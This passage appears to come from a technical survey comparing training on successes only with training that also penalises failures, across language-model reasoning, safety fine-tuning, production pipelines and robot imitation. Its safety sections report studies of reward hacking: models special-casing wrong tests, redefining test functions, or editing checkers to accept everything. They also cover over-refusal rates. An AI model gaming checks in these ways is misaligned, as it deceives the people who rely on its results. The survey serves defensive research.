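
Abdolmaleki and colleagues extend the older expectation-maximisation method, which learns only from successes, by rewriting its target. The success-conditioned policy is also what remains after removing the failures from a reference policy:

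$$\pi^{+} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}} - (1-p)\,\pi^{-}}{p}$$

A developer who has the reference model and its failures can therefore aim for the same target as one who has its successes. The training objective combines both kinds of data:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}[\log\pi] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[\log\pi] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

At $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, this is success-only training. At $\alpha=0$, the model learns only from failures, and the KL term keeps the rest of the reference policy in place. The KL term also stops the penalty from growing without limit, as long as $\beta$ is at least $(1-\alpha)/(1-p)$. For the prime question with $\alpha=0$, this minimum is 1.33. In simulated control tasks, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from failures alone needed a $\beta$ above 1, while learning from successes alone worked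 equally well at every value they tried.

The largest benefit came on a robot-stacking task with 140,000 recorded episodes of mixed quality, in which they labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad:

| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 24 |
| Imitate the good actions only | 27 |
| Imitate everything, penalise the bad actions | 77 |
| Imitate everything, give good actions extra weight, penalise bad ones | 93 |

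The filter left too little data, while imitating everything also copied the bad behaviour. A penalty let the robot use the unlabelled episodes while copying less of that behaviour. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the data set to make this effect strong. When they trained the language model Gemma 2B with a learned reward model, the version that used both signals learned fastest, but it was also the quickest to exploit errors in the reward model.

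Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), the method of Chen and colleagues from an earlier section, relies on the same decomposition but has no separate KL term. With $R = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the change in an answer's probability, its loss on a wrong answer is

$$-\log\frac{1-pR}{1-p}$$

At a pass rate of 0.25, this loss is 0 before the update and can fall only to −0.29, even if the wrong answer's probability drops to zero. The loss rises steeply if a wrong answer becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues cap this rise because very heavy penalties lowered accuracy.

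Entropy rose during the NFT runs and fell during the success-only ones, so NFT's lead over success-only training may come partly from keeping the model's attempts varied.

### Penalising the probability itself

RIFT (Liu et al., January 2026) avoids the unlimited penalty by replacing $\log\pi$ with $\pi$ for wrong answers in the loss given earlier. TOPR's penalty is also linear once an answer has become less likely, but it uses $\pi/\mu$, so every wrong answer starts with full weight regardless of length. RIFT does not divide by $\mu$ and may barely penalise long answers, which is one of the earlier reasons for doubting that wrong answers caused its gains.

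Liu and colleagues argue that RIFT helps most when the same problem has both right and wrong answers. Across three models on MATH, its lead over success-only training fell from 11.4 points to 2.9 and 1.9 as the share of such problems fell from 85% to 65% and 32%. On NuminaMath, both the lead and the share were largest for the third model. But RIFT's loss never compares answers to the same problem, so it isn't clear why the mixture should matter.

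### A comparison on the same data

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on one fixed data set. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,069 problems from a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and about 22% of the answers were wrong. The averages cover three maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark:

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66.1 |
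| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | no | 64.6 |
| DPO | yes | 65.8 |
| GRPO without new samples | yes | 66.6 |
| TOPR | yes | 67.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, equal penalties | yes | 67.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, half penalty on good steps | yes | 68.5 |

Their own method limits penalties by subtracting a small multiple of the squared change in log-probability. This term eventually outweighs any gain from lowering an answer's probability further.

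Success-only training performed worst and left the model less accurate than before. However, its maximum learning rate was three times that of the other methods, and its smaller batches led to more than four times as many updates, so overtraining could explain some of the decline. The comparison among the methods that use wrong answers is fairer. Only about one point separates the three best-known ones, with DPO slightly below the starting model.

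### When wrong answers are rare or absent

In the maths data sets described in this section, wrong answers were at least 15% of the total. With only a few percent, their effect depends on how a method weights them. Suppose 95% of the answers to a prompt are right:

- GRPO and NFT automatically give each wrong answer 19 times the weight of a right one, so the two kinds balance.
- Asymmetric REINFORCE can do almost the same within its guarantee, because $V$ can be anything below 0.95. At $V=0.9$, a wrong answer has nine times the weight of a right one.
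- TOPR without a baseline gives wrong answers only 5% of the weight. To give them 80%, as in its best runs, each would need 76 times the weight of a right answer.
- The method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues needs a much stronger KL term. When it learns from failures alone, the minimum $\beta$ rises from 1.33 to 20.
- RIFT multiplies the weight of each wrong answer by 0.2, which makes a small contribution smaller still.

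Giving rare wrong answers a large weight also makes verifier errors more harmful. Suppose a verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects 2% of right ones. If 25% of the model's answers are right, less than 1% of the rejected answers are actually right. If 95% are right, that share rises to more than a quarter, and a method that gives rejected answers 19 times the usual weight would strongly discourage good solutions. A developer with few rejected answers should therefore check them individually, which is practical when there are only a few hundred.

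Training a separate model on wrong answers, as in the ARC experiment, avoids the weighting problem because that model depends on the number of wrong answers rather than their share of the data. A few hundred wrong answers would equal a few percent of the experiment's 6,615 right answers. This method suits tasks where a system ranks or checks existing answers.

Without wrong answers, TOPR and RIFT become ordinary SFT, and so does Asymmetric REINFORCE with a fixed baseline below 1, except for its step size. The method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues also becomes SFT, with an optional KL penalty. DPO has no pairs to compare. GRPO and NFT make no update, because both learn only from prompts that have both right and wrong answers. So if a developer has only demonstrations, switching between these methods gives the model nothing new to learn from.

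Such a developer can still create crude negatives by pairing each question with an answer to a different question. This needs no verifier and hardly any labelling, since a random answer is almost always wrong. In the ARC experiment, accuracy rose from 66% to 70% even when the negatives were answers from an unrelated data set, although some or all of that gain may have come from the change in scoring.

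## Safety training: evidence for and against using good examples only

In safety training, a negative example can itself be dangerous. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a refusal is a positive example and a working recipe is a negative one. To train on the recipe, a developer has to get a person or a model to write it, then store it and probably show it to someone for labelling. A developer who trains only on written refusals doesn't have to produce or handle the recipe.

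Rejection sampling still produces some harmful text, because the model writes the answers that the filter rejects. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, on three sets of harmful requests and got harmful answers 53% to 68% of the time. Ordinary sampling from this model would therefore produce more harmful answers than safe ones on such requests. Lee and colleagues instruct the model to refuse during sampling, so that more answers pass the filter and fewer harmful ones are left over.

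The other argument for leaving out failures is that penalizing them can move probability to answers that appear nowhere in the training data, and in safety training those may be the harmful ones. The penalty also grows without limit on fixed data, as the previous section described.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the gap between it and the rejected answer widens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability must go to other answers, and nothing in the loss controls which ones.

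They showed the effect with prompts that ask the model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. After fine-tuning OLMo-1B on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained the model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as "yes".

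The model gets a word's logit by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for the word. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, so whatever the two words have in common cancels out. Suppose each word's vector is a single number that measures agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, which points towards agreement:

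| Word | Agreement | Probability before | After moving 1 unit | After moving 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | <0.01 |

DPO takes "No" from 17 times as likely as "Never" to 126 times as likely, which lowers the DPO loss as intended. A small step of SFT on "No" would move the context vector in the opposite direction and make "No" more likely.

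DPO can also make models refuse less often when it is meant to teach them to refuse. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from both Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers had the same label, the one a reward model scored higher was preferred. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely relative to another, as in the "No" and "Never" example.

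Their remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. The score they use is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^{+}, h^{-} \rangle - \lVert h^{+} \rVert^2$$

where $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Pairs with high scores displace the most probability. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, refusal rates rose. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, and keeping more brought the problem back.

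These results are strong evidence against using nearly identical preference pairs, but weaker evidence for dropping negatives altogether, because the best remedy still involved training on rejected answers and the comparison did not include SFT on refusals alone.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later weakened the penalty instead of removing pairs. They multiplied the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 1. This makes preferred answers more likely than under ordinary DPO but narrows the gap that DPO tries to widen, so they recommend a factor close to 1. In the three-word example, "No" would gain probability only if the factor were below about 0.13, which is almost SFT. Their experiments used general chat preferences, where displacement is often harmless, so the results don't show whether a mild reduction would have preserved the refusals.

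### Cheating after perfect filtering

The case against positive-only training starts from the fact that a filter usually checks an outcome, while imitation copies the whole text that led to it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether this can teach a model to cheat even when no training example contains cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one, which counted as reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. The experiment had four steps:

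1. They sampled solutions with an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special cases. With this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected ones without cheating, and removed any cheats that remained. A judge model did most of the checking, and a manual search caught two or three more cheats. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, either with the original instruction or with a more innocent prompt.
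4. They measured cheating on held-out problems of the same kind.

Training with the original instruction reduced cheating. Training with the innocent prompt raised cheating significantly above the untrained model's level, even though every solution in the data was honest.

The proposed explanation is that the reasoning in the examples taught the model to think about cheating. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the test incorrectly gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, then wrote correct code. The filter checked only the code, so it accepted this solution.

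Some made-up numbers show how training on honest examples can increase cheating. Suppose that with an innocent prompt the model considers cheating on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it cheats on 5%. With the instruction, it considers cheating on 56% of problems and so cheats on 28%, the rate in the experiment. After the filter removes the cheats, 28 of the remaining 72 solutions, or 39%, still contain thoughts of cheating. A model that learns these examples under the innocent prompt will consider cheating on 39% of problems. Cheating falls to zero if the model also learns never to go through with it, but rises from 5% to 19% if it still does so half the time.

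This doesn't contradict the guarantee for success conditioning, because the policy that produced the data had a different prompt and cheated 28% of the time.

The same arithmetic fits the results on other models. Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 on the 4o-mini examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in the other two, which already cheated often. A model that considers cheating on 80% of problems would do so less after training on examples where the rate is 39%. But every model cheated more after training with the innocent prompt than after training with the original instruction.

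The explanation is plausible, but no one has yet tested whether the code itself also causes part of the effect. In the discussion of the post, several readers suggested training on the code alone, without the reasoning, and the author agreed that this would be valuable. The result comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say that the mechanism is almost certainly not why the most capable models cheat today.

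### Dropping cheats or penalising them

Later experiments tested a related choice in reinforcement learning, between dropping cheating samples and training against them. *Steering RL Training* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution redefine the function that ran the tests. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of held-out problems. With a perfect cheating detector, dropping the cheating samples from training reduced the rate to 0.9%, and penalising them reduced it to about zero.

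This is close to a direct comparison between discarding negative examples and training against them, although both versions still trained against ordinary wrong answers. The difference was small on average, but cheating gradually increased in some of the runs that discarded the cheating solutions. The filter removed solutions that redefined the tests only if they also failed to solve the problem. Correct solutions that redefined the tests stayed in the data, so redefining the tests became more common. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same weakness with more runs in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Cheating emerged in four out of ten runs despite the filter.

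A filter that checks only whether the tests pass does worse, because it keeps solutions that passed by cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected 16,000 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini, which could edit the file that checked its answers. They kept the 15,599 that passed, but about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

Fine-tuning on this set barely changed how often models cheated at first, but one model cheated far more after subsequent reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. When it was fine-tuned first, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by making the checking function accept everything. On a separate programming benchmark, the share of its passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly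 cheated after the same training.

When Khalifa and colleagues checked the arithmetic directly and removed every cheat before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Its rate of real solutions reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. So clean positive examples were enough here, unlike in the experiment with 146 examples. One likely reason is that nobody had instructed o4-mini to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained little reasoning about cheating.

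### What inspection can miss

Reading the training text may not be enough to find everything a model will learn from it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed one model to love an animal and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. A second model, trained on the paraphrases, became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so it may depend on the fine-tuning method. Subliminal learning can't fully explain the cheating result, which carried over between different models.

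Good examples from another field can also weaken a model's existing safety training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this problem by fine-tuning safety-trained Qwen models on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all because a science question mentioned the poison ricin, so a filter for harmful content would have removed almost nothing.

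### Safety training on approved answers

The change of prompt that increased cheating can also teach good behaviour. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In the central step, quoted in thezvi's *On Deliberative Alignment*, the developers put the relevant rules in the prompt, let the model generate its reasoning and answer, and then delete the rules from the training data. A reward model filters the results (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026), and the developers fine-tune on what is left. The model learns to reason as if the rules were still in its prompt, just as GPT-4o-mini learned to reason as if it still had the instruction to pass the tests.

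This supervised stage uses only approved answers, but the full method does not. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a later reinforcement learning stage, in which a reward model with access to the safety rules scores the model's answers.

Later work has relied more on the supervised stage. *STAR-1* is a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules, chosen using GPT-4o's scores. Fine-tuning on it improved safety by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, with a slight loss of reasoning ability.

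In ThinkSafe, a method from Lee and colleagues, the model being trained writes its own training answers, so no stronger model is needed. It is given an added instruction to refuse when the request is harmful, but not when the request is harmless. A separate safety model removes any answer it judges unsafe, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest without the instruction. Lee and colleagues report that on Qwen3-0.6B this gave better safety than GRPO, which also learns from failures, and similar reasoning ability in about a seventh of the time. This is encouraging for positive-only training, but it comes from one very small model.

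They also derive a limit on how much filtering can change the answers to harmless requests. If the safety model accepts 98% of the answers to a request, the average accuracy of the accepted answers is within 2 percentage points of the original. The limit applies to the filtered answers, which the fine-tuned model may fit imperfectly.

### Where refusals should stop

If the training data contain only refusals, a model gets the lowest possible loss by refusing every request, which makes it safe but useless. The same problem can arise within a single topic. Suppose the data contain nine refusals of harmful requests about killing people and one helpful answer to a harmless request about killing a frozen computer program. If the model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, its loss is lowest when it refuses both kinds 90% of the time.

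Adding negative examples wouldn't necessarily stop a model from refusing harmless requests. Razin and colleagues' preference data included rejected answers, but every prompt was unsafe, so nothing in the data discouraged such refusals. To learn the difference, a model needs examples of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. A helpful answer to a harmless request that looks dangerous is a positive example that also makes the model less likely to refuse similar requests.

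Lee and colleagues compared several sets of approved answers on harmful requests and on XSTest, whose harmless requests can look harmful at first glance. DirectRefusal teaches refusals without any reasoning, while SafeChain uses longer reasoning from a larger model. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of needless refusals on XSTest, in percent:

| Training data | Harmful answers, 0.6B model | Needless refusals, 0.6B model | Harmful answers, 1.7B model | Needless refusals, 1.7B model |
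|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 5.2 | 46.6 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 26.7 | 61.6 |
| SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 1.6 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 10.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 37.4 | 6.4 | 22.5 | 2.0 |

All four methods fine-tune on good answers only, so the large differences in their results come from which answers they use and how they train on them. DirectRefusal halved the smaller model's rate of harmful answers but made it refuse most harmless requests. SafeChain's perfect score on XSTest means little, because that model also answered most of the harmful requests. ThinkSafe substantially reduced harmful answers and only slightly increased needless refusals, so a model can learn reasonably well which requests to refuse from good examples alone.

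The safety filter does little to produce this boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. A model that checks answers only for harm will accept a needless refusal, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. ThinkSafe avoids the problem mainly because the model rarely refuses harmless requests before safety training, and its ordinary answers to them go into the training data. If a developer started with a model that refused too often, the same filter would keep the needless refusals, and the trained model would still refuse too often. Fixing this would require a second check for whether the answer is helpful.

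Other remedies also change the content of the examples. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) cites a proposal to mix refusals with maths problems to reduce needless refusals. Maths problems don't look dangerous, so they probably teach a model less about the boundary between harmful and harmless than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that reasoning about individual cases as well as general rules makes a model safer and less likely to refuse needlessly.

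### From benchmarks to high-stakes use

The safety results above come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and automatic judges decided which answers were harmful. The cheating experiments measured shortcuts in programming exercises. These results do not directly show whether a much more capable model would pick up a dangerous habit in the same way, for example while managing a company's servers.

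The remaining failure rates are also far too high for such uses. After ThinkSafe training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in one benchmark. Even if a model responds to 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests without giving a harmful answer, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. People who deliberately look for weaknesses will find them more often than a random test does.

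Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. If cheating develops in four runs out of ten, a developer who tries the method three times has about a 22% chance of seeing no cheating in any of them. A developer of a very large model may be able to afford only one full run.

A developer has to provoke these failures to measure them. Training on good examples only can reduce the number of dangerous answers the developer has to produce and store, but testing will still produce some.

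## Use in production models and in robotics

In the pipelines that large developers have documented, success-only training is usually one of several stages. The developers' technical reports describe the methods and the amount of data used, but the effect of a single stage is hard to isolate because adding a stage usually also adds new data.

### Between two rounds of reinforcement learning

The best-known example is still DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe four stages:

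1. They fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. They trained it with GRPO until its reasoning stopped improving.
3. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks. They then fine-tuned on the whole set.
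4. They ran reinforcement learning again, with rewards for correctness and for human preferences.

Stage 3 did not continue from the model that had produced the answers. According to the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers went back to the base model and trained it for two passes over the data. The model at the end of stage 3 had therefore had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it reasoned about as well as the stage 2 model:

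| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

Training on correct answers was thus enough to transfer the reasoning to a fresh model. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering, because the data changed at the same time. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the added software and general data. The general examples made up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens, because they were much shorter.

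Lambert reports that the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same recipe. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's July report, describes a more recent case, a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. Tencent first used GRPO to improve the model's reasoning, then sampled four answers per query from it and kept about a million. It then went back to the pretrained checkpoint and trained it on these answers and on examples that give an answer without reasoning.

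They say they chose this design because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to produce reasoning on a large scale, and because fine-tuning the resulting model further would have preserved its narrow range of outputs. They found that one cycle was enough. In a final round of reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of the model on tasks with graded scores, such as pointing at an object, and another on tasks with right or wrong answers, then merged the two copies' parameters.

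The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest competitor of similar size. That lead reflects the whole pipeline, including a different underlying model, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the success-only stage.

### What the filters keep

Tencent's developers kept an answer only if it scored above a threshold set for its task and a language model judged its reasoning coherent and consistent with the image. They also favoured queries on which the sampled answers agreed, to avoid rewarding lucky guesses.

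Guessing is a problem for a filter that checks only the answer. A model that picks at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Requiring all four attempts to be right would lower a guesser's chance of passing to 0.4%. But it would also reject 99.6% of the hard problems that the model solves without guessing a quarter of the time, while keeping 66% of those it solves nine times out of ten. Tencent's preference for agreement is milder than this rule, but it still adds to filtering's existing bias towards easy prompts.

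Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMind*, made nearly the opposite choice for a robot-planning model at ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. They sampled several answers to each prompt from Qwen3-VL-8B and sorted the prompts into three groups:

- easy, if every answer was right
- uncertain, if only some were
- hard, if none was

They fine-tuned on the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones, and saved the hard ones for later reinforcement learning. At this stage, they used wrong answers only to choose the prompts.

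This selection raised the average over 18 benchmarks to 68.7, compared with 66.6 for fine-tuning on randomly chosen prompts. Nearly half of the difference came from four tests of general ability, where fine-tuning lowered the original model's average of 75.7 to 72.8 with selected prompts and 68.4 with random ones. So the selection helped partly because the model lost less of its existing ability.

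A similar selection didn't help Chaudhry's supervised runs, but it left only 73 problems, whereas Wang and colleagues still had 349,000 examples. Dropping prompts probably does less harm when many similar ones remain.

The sorting can save more time than it takes if answers are easy to check. For 50,000 prompts about locating points in images, sorting and training together took 65 minutes, compared with 79 minutes for training on all of them. For general image questions, where a language model had to score the answers, the total rose to 110 minutes, 85% of which was sorting.

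### Merging several teachers

A success-only stage can also combine what several models have learned, as in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Kuaishou's model reads a user's history, writes out some reasoning and predicts which short video, product, advertisement or live stream the user will choose next.

Reinforcement learning on all four areas together generally gave weaker results than training a specialist for each. The developers therefore trained four specialists and kept their attempts in which the predicted item matched one the user had chosen. After removing poor reasoning, they fine-tuned a single model on the rest. Unlike DeepSeek and Tencent, they started this stage from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, on data from all four areas.

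Recall@K is the share of the items a user chose that appear among the model's K recommendations. With reasoning switched on, the results in percent were:

| Area | Recall@1, mixed training | Recall@1, merged model | Recall@64, mixed training | Recall@64, specialists | Recall@64, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short video | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Products | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.79 | 3.87 | 4.19 |
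| Advertisements | 1.32 | 1.34 | 5.86 | 7.39 | 7.50 |
| Live streams | 2.46 | 2.53 | 16.03 | 18.62 | 18.35 |

The merged model's first recommendation was hardly better than before. With reasoning switched off, it was often worse, and Recall@1 for live streams fell from 2.37 to 1.96. But Recall@64 improved in every area, and the single model did about as well as the four specialists or better. This trade-off suits a recommender because users see many items.

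This is the reverse of the pattern in the diversity experiments, where success-only training improved the first attempt but reduced coverage over many attempts. The model here learned from four different teachers rather than from its own successes. Earlier reinforcement learning had probably already narrowed its output, so the new examples could broaden it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the merged model also had more training than the model it started from.

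The specialists did learn from failures, but the developers gave misses less weight than hits because almost every sampled recommendation misses. With equal weights, training was more likely to collapse, and the model produced more codes that matched no item.

### Consolidation and transfer

DeepSeek, Tencent and Kuaishou all use success-only training to consolidate what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, or to transfer it to another model. Their reports only partly explain why they leave out failures at this stage, but several reasons are plausible. A model succeeds more often after reinforcement learning, so discarding its failures wastes less data. The model being trained is also usually different from the one that produced the answers. It may rarely make the same mistakes, and repeatedly penalising it for a fixed set of wrong answers can destabilise it. Correct answers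 are useful whichever model wrote them, and developers can edit them or combine them with other data. The next round of reinforcement learning can address the new model's own mistakes.

DeepSeek's small models are the clearest case of transfer. The developers fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps:

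| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Failures still contributed indirectly to this result, because the correct answers came from a far larger model that had itself learned from failures. Those answers probably included solutions that the smaller model would hardly ever have found. The developers also found that reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned models significantly further. The result mainly shows that a better source of successes can matter more than the choice of training method.

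Developers of software agents have another reason to collect successes in advance. Checking a change to a large program can require building the program and running all its tests. If that takes ten minutes and each update needs fresh results, 1,000 updates add about a week of waiting. With rejection sampling, the developer can run the tests in parallel beforehand and then train without interruption.

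Guo and colleagues say that slow evaluation kept them from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering, and they planned to try rejection sampling or asynchronous evaluation instead. The software examples they added in stage 3 raised the score on Aider-Polyglot by 19 points, but the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs, rose by only one point, from 44.6% to 45.6%. A developer who uses rejection sampling to collect successful runs also has to check that they didn't pass by tampering with the tests, since even a small share of such runs can teach a model to cheat.

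### Robots with few demonstrations

Collecting successful examples for robots is slow because a person usually has to guide the machine through each one. Failed attempts can damage hardware, so many data sets contain only demonstrations. But a successful demonstration may still include hesitation or a dropped object, and ordinary behavior cloning copies them too.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use a video-language model to find the better moments. They show it the video up to a given point, state that the robot completes the task, and read off the probability that the next word is "True". With $r_t$ as the logarithm of this probability, the weight on each step of the demonstration is

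$$w_t = \min\big\{e^{\,0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\; 2\big\}$$

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the weight is 1.25, and if it falls back to 0.1, the weight is 0.80. The probability would have to rise 32-fold for the weight to reach its limit of 2. The weighting is mild, so a bad moment keeps most of its influence. The weights are always positive, which keeps the objective bounded, as in weighted behaviour cloning.

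The test used a small robot arm and six tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. The starting policy had already trained on 200 hours of data from the same type of arm. The scores are out of ten attempts, with partial credit for completing part of a task:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain cloning | Weighted cloning | Gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 4 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
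| Doll into a box | 0 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Cube into a cup | 4 | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Stacking two cubes | 1.3 | 1 | 2.3 | +1.3 |
| Toy car into a box | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Pen into a cup | 1.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 | +0.7 |

Overall, plain cloning earned 48% of the possible points and weighted cloning earned 68%. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain on any one task. But if the two methods were equally good, weighted cloning would score higher on all six tasks only about once in 64 experiments.

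The improvement comes partly from the video-language model's knowledge of what progress looks like, not only from the demonstrations. In Qin and Springenberg's simulated kitchen task, too, quality scores produced most of the gain. Chen, Harrison and colleagues warn that the estimates can be unreliable when success depends on small objects or precise alignment.

A related score can help verify whether a robot's attempt succeeded. In a test with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the best version ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time. A developer could use the score to filter a robot's attempts without labelling them by hand, although the robot would still have to make those attempts.

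### Finding good runs in unlabelled data

Sometimes a developer has a few demonstrations known to be good and a large archive of runs that nobody has sorted. Learning to separate good from bad in this situation is called positive-unlabelled learning. The unlabelled data can stand in for the missing negatives because they are a mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of the archive is good, then

$$\text{archive} = \alpha\,(\text{good}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{bad}), \qquad \text{bad} = \frac{\text{archive} - \alpha\,(\text{good})}{1-\alpha}$$

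Suppose that 60% of the runs in an archive are good, and that the robot grips firmly in 90% of good runs and in 62% of all runs. The share of bad runs with a firm grip is then (0.62 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.4 = 20%, although nobody has labelled any bad runs. The same subtraction recovers a policy's failures from its overall behaviour and its successes. It requires an estimate of $\alpha$ (here 60%), which can't be estimated from the good examples alone.

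In 2023, Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, developed a method that doesn't need this share. It works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of good runs, typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the archive.
2. Create artificial negatives by pairing the robot's situation at one moment with an action from another moment, or with a random action.
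3. Train several classifiers to tell the good pairs from the artificial ones.
4. Average each classifier's scores over every run in the archive, and keep the runs that most classifiers rate above a threshold.
5. Use these runs as the new good set, and repeat from step 2 until the set hardly changes.
6. Clone the behaviour in the final set.

Only the filter trains on the artificial negatives, so the robot's policy still learns from positive examples alone. These negatives resemble the mismatched question-answer pairs that can serve as crude negatives for a language model.

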